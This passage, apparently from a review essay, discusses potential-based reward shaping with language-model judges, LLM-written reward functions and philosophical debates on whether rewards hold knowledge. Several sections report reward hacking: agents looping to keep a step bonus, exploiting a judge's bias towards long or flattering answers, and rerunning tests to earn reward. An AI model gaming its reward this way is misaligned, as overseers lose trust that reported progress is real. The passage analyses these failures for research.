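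These preferences are sensible if the judge is right, but its errors can now change what the agent prefers. Suppose an agent can finish a task in 20 actions by one route or 21 by another. It makes equal progress along both, but the judge wrongly gives every intermediate situation a potential of 0.25 on the shorter route and 0.75 on the longer one. Success earns 10 in these experiments, so the return is about 3.57 for the shorter route and 3.66 for the longer one. With ρ = 1, the agent would prefer the shorter route despite the judge's mistake.

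The judge used in training often made such mistakes, choosing the wrong milestone for 30% of the ScienceWorld situations in the accuracy test. But the large reward for success limits their effect. From the start of an attempt, the potentials can add at most 0.99 to the return, while success within the limit of 30 actions adds at least 1.69. The judge's errors can therefore change which successful route has the highest return, but they cannot give a failed attempt a higher return than a successful one.

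Setting ρ to 1 would not fully restore the theorem's guarantee, which requires the final potential to be 0. Zhao and colleagues set the final potential to 1 after a success and to the judge's last score after a failure. Suppose an agent has a score of 0.9 and 30 actions left. Ignoring the current potential, which affects both options equally, waiting until the end is worth 0.99³⁰ × 0.9 = 0.67. An action with a 5% chance of immediate success, and a final score of 0 otherwise, is worth only 0.05 × (10 + 0.99) = 0.55. The agent would earn more by waiting, although waiting never completes the task. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their objective lacks the classical guarantee.

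### The same kind of score, used in two ways

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps the guarantee that shaping does not change which policies are optimal. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images of a simulated robot arm, and a network learns a score from these comparisons, as in reward learning from human preferences. The score is scaled to between 0 and 0.9 and used as the potential, which is 0 in terminal states.

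The model's accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 75.3% across seven tasks, while always choosing the first image would achieve 49.5%. In four tasks, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time. The agents still learned faster than with the task reward alone, though only slightly in the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. On a button-pressing task with 59.4% accuracy, they also learned faster than with a hand-designed reward.

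In a door-opening task, Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, the agents learned to open the door. Early in training they tended to do worse than agents without the bonus, but later they did better, perhaps because the bonus made them explore more.

An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses the same kind of score directly as a reward. When Müller and Kudenko added that score to the task reward, the resulting policies were worse in three of five tasks. In both methods, the vision-language model stores the knowledge about buttons and doors. That knowledge, including its errors, enters the agent's objective unless the added terms cancel. The direct score does not cancel, so a wrong label becomes part of the objective, as human forecasts do in a conflated reward.

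A small change in the reward formula can make a large difference. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model to judge progress, using about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. The obvious bonus is the gain in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). But if the agent has a discount factor γ, this bonus exceeds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) by (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, so the agent earns something for staying in a nearly finished state. On three real-robot tasks, the success rate was 85.0% with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and 41.3% without this form of shaping. Without it, the robots reached states that were "good enough" and stopped there.

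The cancellation protects the objective only from errors in the bonus. Tan and colleagues also use the judge to decide when a task is finished, and give a task reward of 1 once estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the judge scores a near miss as a success, the robot can learn to produce near misses. In a test with 180 recorded attempts, the judge classified 92.8% of outcomes correctly.

### Milestones for a web agent

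Some developers of language agents knowingly give up the guarantee. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained an agent to carry out tasks on websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, writes subgoals for each task, and a network learns to predict the agent's progress through them. The agent receives a bonus proportional to the change in this prediction. An agent built on the open model Gemma 3 completed 43.0% of the test tasks, compared with 35.1% for the same model trained with an earlier method. Without the progress network, its success rate levelled off at about 35%.

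The paper acknowledges that practical methods relax policy invariance to make potentials easier to learn. It also argues that the bonus does not bias the agent, because the network that estimates the chance of success learns only from final outcomes. But the bonus could still bias the agent, because the policy trains on returns that include it.

The subgoals also reflect debatable assumptions about what the tasks require. In a validation set, about 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one subgoal. The bonus could therefore favour the route in Gemini's subgoals over another that works just as well.

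### Rewards written as code

A language model can also put its knowledge into the reward by writing the reward function. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 do this for small grid puzzles. The rewards did not have to be potential-based. In LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava, they lowered the average success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. In a larger puzzle with a key and a locked door, they raised it from 2.3% to 58.3%, but results varied greatly between reward functions. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

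Some of the reward functions contained factual mistakes, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions. In a later experiment, the model received a complete description of these numbers, and automatic checks found no invalid actions in its code. The bonus for steps forward is a different kind of failure, because moving forward often helps an agent reach its goal. The agent walks in circles because it keeps the bonus when it returns to where it started, as with Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. Better knowledge of the puzzle would not by itself fix this.

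Wang, Tang and colleagues also let the model revise its code after seeing training results and warnings about common failures. The success rate rose to 97.6% in the key puzzle, but in LavaGap it reached only 54.4%, below the rate without any bonus. Much of the benefit may come from the warnings. When the model received them from the start, revising the code brought no statistically significant improvement in any of six comparisons across three language models and two puzzles.

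### When the judge's score is the whole reward

Open-ended tasks such as writing often have no separate task reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in which a language model scores each response against a list of criteria. It models the score as the sum of the true reward, the judge's biases and random noise. A bias towards long or flattering answers is then part of the reward, and nothing cancels it.

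Agents can also learn to imitate the signs of progress. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a judge that rewards repeated attempts to fix a program and test it again. The agent can earn this reward by running the same test command several times. The remedy is a set of automatic checks that penalise such patterns but never give a positive reward, so the agent cannot gain reward from the checks.

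Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, train language models to write mathematical proofs and score each step with the proof checker Lean instead of a pretrained judge. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's success rate rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on one benchmark and stayed at about 19% on another. Kim and Yun interpret their method as approximate potential-based shaping, in which the potential is the probability that a partial proof can be completed. Lean's check of a single step does not estimate this probability, since it can establish that the step is valid but a valid step may not help complete the proof.

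## Arguments about factual content and misleading labels

When a language model scores an agent's progress, the facts behind the score come from the language model. It is less clear whether those facts still count as knowledge once the score is part of a reward. Decision theorists faced a version of this problem decades ago, when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their choices.

### Same choices, different beliefs

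A shopkeeper has room for either umbrellas or sunscreen and thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. A second shopkeeper thinks the chance of rain is 1/3, but money matters more to her when it rains, perhaps because her roof leaks.

| Chance of rain | Stock | Utility in rain | Utility in sunshine | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Umbrellas | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 1/2 | Sunscreen | 2 | 6 | 4 |
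| 1/3 | Umbrellas | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| 1/3 | Sunscreen | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |

Both prefer umbrellas. They would also agree about any other stock, as long as the second shopkeeper's utilities are always 1.5 times the first's in rain and 0.75 times the first's in sunshine. This is because 1/3 × 1.5 and 2/3 × 0.75 both equal 1/2.

Economists call such utilities *state-dependent*. Leonard Savage's theory derives a single set of probabilities from a person's preferences, but only on the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane discussed this problem in 1990. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms for preferences that depend on events. Many sets of probabilities fit such preferences, so Karni and Schmeidler add an economic argument for choosing one.

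Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a general method for changing the probabilities attributed to a person without changing the choices they imply. An observer can replace the person's probability p for a state with almost any other probability c, then multiply the utilities in that state by p/c. This can move an entire forecast into the utilities. For example, someone who is 90% sure of rain makes the same choices as someone who considers rain and sunshine equally likely but has utilities 1.8 times as large in rain and 0.2 times as large in sunshine.

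New evidence does not help the observer. Suppose both shopkeepers see a dark cloud, which they consider three times as likely before rain as before sunshine. The first now puts the chance of rain at 3/4 and the second at 3/5. Umbrellas and sunscreen have expected utilities of 7 and 3 for the first shopkeeper, and 8.4 and 3.6 for the second. Both of the second shopkeeper's values are 1.2 times the first's, so the two still agree about every choice.

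Wiewiora's equivalence also holds throughout learning, since the same potential can be put in either the reward or the starting Q-values without affecting any choice. But the shopkeepers disagree about the chance of rain, and at most one of them can be right. The Q-values of Wiewiora's two learners don't conflict in this way, because adding the potential to one learner's table gives the other's. The two cases also differ in what is moved, since a potential is a guess about future reward and so already combines facts about the environment with facts about the reward.

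### What makes a component factual

People who say a component contains knowledge may mean that it carries information, can be correct or incorrect, responds to evidence, or is useful for many goals. A component can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

| Criterion | Fixed potential | Learned value function | Reward learned over many lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | If the designer used facts to write it | Yes | Yes |
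| Can be correct or incorrect | Only if read as a forecast | Yes | Disputed |
| Responds to evidence | No | Yes | During the search for it, and later if it has a memory |
| Serves many goals | No | Only together with other components | Only goals like those in training |

Carrying information is a weak criterion for knowledge. A locksmith can work out the shape of a lock from the notches in its key, but nobody would say the key knows anything about the lock.

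A value function can be correct or incorrect because it forecasts the return. A potential can be incorrect only if we read it as a forecast, which the shaping theorem does not require. In the experiment with boxes of food, the best reward function assigned 0.3 to eating with one box open. Other numbers might have led to fewer meals, but it is unclear what would make 0.3 false.

Some researchers hope to express everything an agent knows as predictions. One tool for this is the *general value function*, which predicts any chosen signal the way an ordinary value function predicts reward. In *When Is A Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) say that the idea of predictions as knowledge is underdeveloped. They compare the predictions of general value functions with the requirements of truth and justification in philosophical theories of knowledge.

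A later paper, *What's a good prediction?*, uses a thought experiment and an example from the game Minecraft to show that accuracy and usefulness can conflict. The four-cell corridor shows this too. If all six Q-values are 0.1 too high, every forecast is wrong, but the agent still walks to G. If instead five are exact and the value of moving right from C is 0.8 rather than 1, the table is more accurate on average, but the agent turns back at C because moving left has a value of 0.81.

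The key opens one lock, while a drawing of the lock could help someone with many goals, such as cutting a new key, picking the lock or ordering a replacement. A model of the dynamics is like the drawing, because an agent can plan with it for any reward. Values for one reward are not enough for an agent to pursue a different one, although an observer who also knows the original reward can sometimes recover the dynamics from them.

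### Shopping lists and food calls

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains this with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. When the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag if the list is a shopping list, but in the list if it is an inventory. Millikan calls the shopping list *directive* and the inventory *descriptive*.

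An agent's model of the corridor is descriptive in this sense, and its reward for entering G is directive. Its value estimates are descriptive too, but the agent also uses them to choose actions.

Millikan argues that some representations are both descriptive and directive. A hen's food call is directive because it brings her chicks to the food. The chicks get fed only if there is food where she calls, so the call also describes where food is. The call presumably leads directly to movement, without the chick forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat and concluding that it should move.

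For this reason, Millikan considers such a representation more primitive than a belief or a desire. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure goal only by combining it with facts. A table of Q-values resembles the food call because an agent can pick the action with the largest value without knowing where its moves lead. V\* on its own resembles it less, because the agent has to combine it with a model of the dynamics to choose an action.

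On Millikan's theory, a representation's function is the effect that explains why representations of that kind, or the mechanisms that produce them, have persisted. Its descriptive content is the condition that must hold for it to perform that function in the normal way. This could give the bonus for opening boxes a truth condition after all. The search kept the bonus because agents that had practised on the boxes later got more food from them. On this reading, the bonus directs the agent to open boxes and also describes boxes as a source of food. That description would be false in a world where the boxes stay empty forever.

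A hand-written potential would have to get its function from the designer's purpose, so a designer who fills one with random numbers just to illustrate the theorem has not described anything.

Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations both describe and direct, then the core assumptions of theories like Millikan's imply that all representations do. In that case, having both functions would not distinguish a reward from a map.

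### Can a desire also be a belief?

A more technical debate is about whether rational desires could just be beliefs about what is good. In *Desire as belief*, Lewis (1988) opposes this idea and defends a view he traces to David Hume, that people do what will serve their desires according to their beliefs. If Lewis's argument ruled out every state that is both a belief and a desire, it would count against components that play both roles.

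The *desire-as-belief thesis* says that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Let A be the statement that she takes a certain job, and let Å be the statement that taking it would be good. With desires measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the thesis is

V(A) = P(Å)

V(A) is the strength of her desire for A, and P(Å) is her probability for Å.

Lewis's simplest refutation assumes that learning A does not change how desirable A is. The thesis then implies that learning A does not change the probability of Å either, so A and Å must be independent. Suppose they are, and each has probability 1/2. The four combinations of true and false then have probability 1/4 each. If the agent learns that at least one of the two statements is true, this rules out one combination and leaves three with probability 1/3 each. The probability of Å rises to 2/3, but its probability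 given A is still 1/2. The statements are no longer independent, so the thesis cannot hold both before and after the agent learns this.

In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson reject the assumption about learning. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the desirability of a statement is how welcome it would be to learn that the statement is true. News that someone already expects is less welcome. If an outcome is 10 better than its alternative and learning nothing has a value of 0, the outcome has a desirability of 5 when its probability is 1/2 but only 1 when its probability is 0.9. Bradley and Stefánsson use a different argument to refute versions of the thesis with only two levels of goodness.

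In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. He thinks both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept this. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the proposal is consistent with Jeffrey's theory if statements about value have no fixed content.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, find a related way to save the original thesis by letting the meaning of "good" depend on the person's state of mind, so that Å can change with her beliefs. Lewis anticipated this reply and considered it too easy a victory. Byrne and Hájek suggested replacing Jeffrey's theory with *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than what it would be evidence for. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that this does not save the thesis, because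 versions of Lewis's argument still work under certain assumptions.

A value function has the form Broome proposes, with reward in place of goodness. It is not the probability of a single fixed statement such as "this state is good", so Lewis's proof does not prevent it from being both a forecast and a guide to action.

Decision theory has a counterpart to the distinction between reward and value. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person's utilities as resulting from her probabilities together with her "intrinsic" utilities, which apply to what she ultimately cares about. Intrinsic utility corresponds to the task reward, and the other utilities correspond to V\*. This favours the labelling view, because factual information is used only when the person works out what would serve her ultimate concerns.

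### If reward is only a training signal

Renaming a variable does not change what a program does, so the fact that a designer calls a number "reward" cannot show that it is part of the agent's goal.

Turner goes further in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that trained agents generally do not try to get reward. When someone eats pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if those thoughts helped to cause the action. Similarly, rewarding a robot for putting trash in a can strengthens its routines for recognising and picking up trash. If the robot later learns that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, its training has given it no reason to press the button itself. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

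Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours agents that seek red objects. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume thorough exploration, and Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

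If this is right, a fact stored in the reward function is not stored in the agent's goal. It is more like a fact that a teacher uses to decide when to praise a student. Turner notes in a footnote that rewards are usually read as statements of what the designer ultimately prefers, and that reward shaping is the most prominent exception.

The essay reports no experiments, and Turner limits its argument to algorithms that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment. Turner has also not analysed how the argument changes for an agent that starts as a pretrained language model. The argument does not apply to every program. For example, the corridor agent that plans with its table of stored advantages does maximise those numbers.

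Turner also claims that reward is not a kind of utility function, because its role is to change the agent rather than to express how good outcomes are. *Utility versus Reward function* proves that, for an agent that knows how many steps it will take, every reward function has a matching utility function that leads to the same policies, and vice versa. The match is not unique, because one can add a reward at one step and subtract it at a later one, as potential-based shaping does. These results describe the policies an agent with perfect calculations would choose, so they are compatible with Turner's claim about what reward does to a network in training.

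### If a reward can go out of date

If an agent fails because a component that steers its actions no longer fits the world, anyone who denies that the component contained knowledge should be able to explain what it lacked.

Anyone who holds the labelling view needs to explain why the facts in a reward don't count as knowledge. The reward component's format is not a sufficient reason, because a model of the dynamics is also a list of numbers. The name "reward" is not sufficient either. If a designer's label cannot turn a forecast into a goal, it also cannot stop the forecast from being knowledge.

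The example of the key gives a better reason. A key works because it matches the shape of the lock, and it fails when someone changes the lock. Similarly, a penalty for pressing "left" keeps the corridor agent on course until someone swaps the controls. The key and the penalty both fit their surroundings, but nothing uses them to infer anything else. On this view, a component contains knowledge only if some part of the system combines its content with other information.

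Many rewards fail this requirement, but some meet it. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, the reward network had to combine information it had stored from the agent's current lifetime with regularities from many earlier lifetimes. A defender of containment can point out that this network is still a memory, even though it is called a reward.

### Components with both roles

A middle position is that some components both describe and direct, and that there is no unique way to separate the two. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot illustrates this. Its average reward for searching on a low battery is −0.5 if the battery lasts half the time, a search brings in two cans and the penalty for a rescue is 3. The average is also −0.5 if the battery lasts only one time in six and the penalty is 1. The same number can therefore reflect an unreliable battery and a small penalty for rescues,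 or a more reliable battery and a larger penalty.

The designer may still have notes that give the battery's reliability and the cost of a rescue separately. In that case the number came from one specific pair of values, even though nobody could recover them from the number alone. An observer can also get a single answer by adding an assumption, as AIRL does when it requires the reward to depend only on the state. The claim that no unique split exists is therefore incomplete until someone says what evidence and assumptions are allowed.

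A signal that has two roles may still have a unique, natural split into parts. While AIRL trains, its imitator receives the sum of a reward and a shaping term. This sum has both roles, but it divides naturally into the two terms, which the program stores separately. A hen's food call, as Millikan describes it, also has two roles but has no separate parts.

### Are the four tests fair?

A component can easily pass the recovery test if the reader already knows enough. A locksmith can recover the lock from the key, and someone who knows the potential function can recover the old corridor from the stored advantages. A fairer test would measure how much better the reader does with the component than without it. Even then, success would show only that the information is there, since the agent may use the component in a completely different way.

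The changed-dynamics test finds components that depend on a fact, whether or not they represent it. For example, the fine for "left" and a copied policy both mislead an agent when the environment changes. The test can also miss stored facts, because a far-sighted agent with an outdated potential eventually finds the new exit even though its potential still describes the old corridor.

Revision is a reasonable requirement for a belief but too strict for knowledge in general. A designer can write the rules of chess into a program's model of the game, and they are facts about how the pieces move even though the program never revises them. The test's result also depends on the period it covers. The bonus for opening boxes never changes during an agent's life, but the search that produced it used evidence from many lives. An agent's policy also changes with experience, but it is not a forecast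 of anything.

If content can be relocated without changing behaviour, that shows only that we cannot tell from behaviour where the content is. Wiewiora showed that a potential can be moved out of the reward in this way, so the relocation test seems to favour the labelling view. But the recipe for state-dependent utilities can also move any forecast of rain out of a person's probabilities and into her utilities without changing her choices. If relocation showed that the content had never belonged where it was, the forecast would never have been a belief, which is absurd.

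The test is more informative when relocation fails, as it does for a conflated reward, where moving V\* changes what the agent pursues.

### Looking inside the program

A program's behaviour and labels don't settle the question, but it also has an internal structure. Elliott asks when two descriptions that fit the same preferences describe the same psychology. *Constructivists* say they always do, because they regard probabilities as just a summary of preferences. *Realists* think people's beliefs help cause their preferences, so two people could make the same choices for different reasons.

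Elliott, a realist, accepts that some differences are only a matter of notation. Multiplying every probability by 10, for example, is like measuring a table in millimetres instead of centimetres. But on Elliott's account, the two shopkeepers' beliefs and desires really differ, because no single conversion rule connects their utilities. A utility of 4 for the first shopkeeper corresponds to 6 for the second if it rains and to 3 if it is sunny.

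Elliott's account also requires beliefs and utilities to be independent, meaning that any set of beliefs can go with any set of utilities. This suggests examining a program by trying to change its beliefs without changing its goals, or the reverse, which should be possible if they are separate parts.

An agent with a model of the corridor and a separate reward for entering G passes this test easily. A programmer needs to edit only the model if the controls are swapped, and only the reward if the prize is doubled. In a table of Q-values, either change affects all six numbers. In the table of stored advantages, doubling the prize changes three numbers and swapping the controls changes all six. Neither table has an entry that concerns only the layout or only the prize, whatever the designer calls it.

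The same approach helps with Wiewiora's two learners. Elliott discusses a theory in which a person's choices depend on both her probabilities and her attitude to risk. On one reading, these two together play the role that a single set of probabilities plays in the standard theory. Similarly, the shaped learner with an outdated potential combines that potential with a learned correction where the unshaped learner uses a single estimate, so the potential alone is only part of a forecast.

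A sceptic could object that the shaped learner never adds the two numbers. It doesn't need to, because the potential does not affect which action looks best. The sum may therefore exist only in the observer's description.

Elliott's method also depends on a sensible way of matching the parts of one theory with those of another, since artificial matches could make very different theories look alike. With tables, the natural match is usually obvious. A large neural network may spread what it has learned about the layout and the prize across the same weights, leaving a programmer no separate part to edit.
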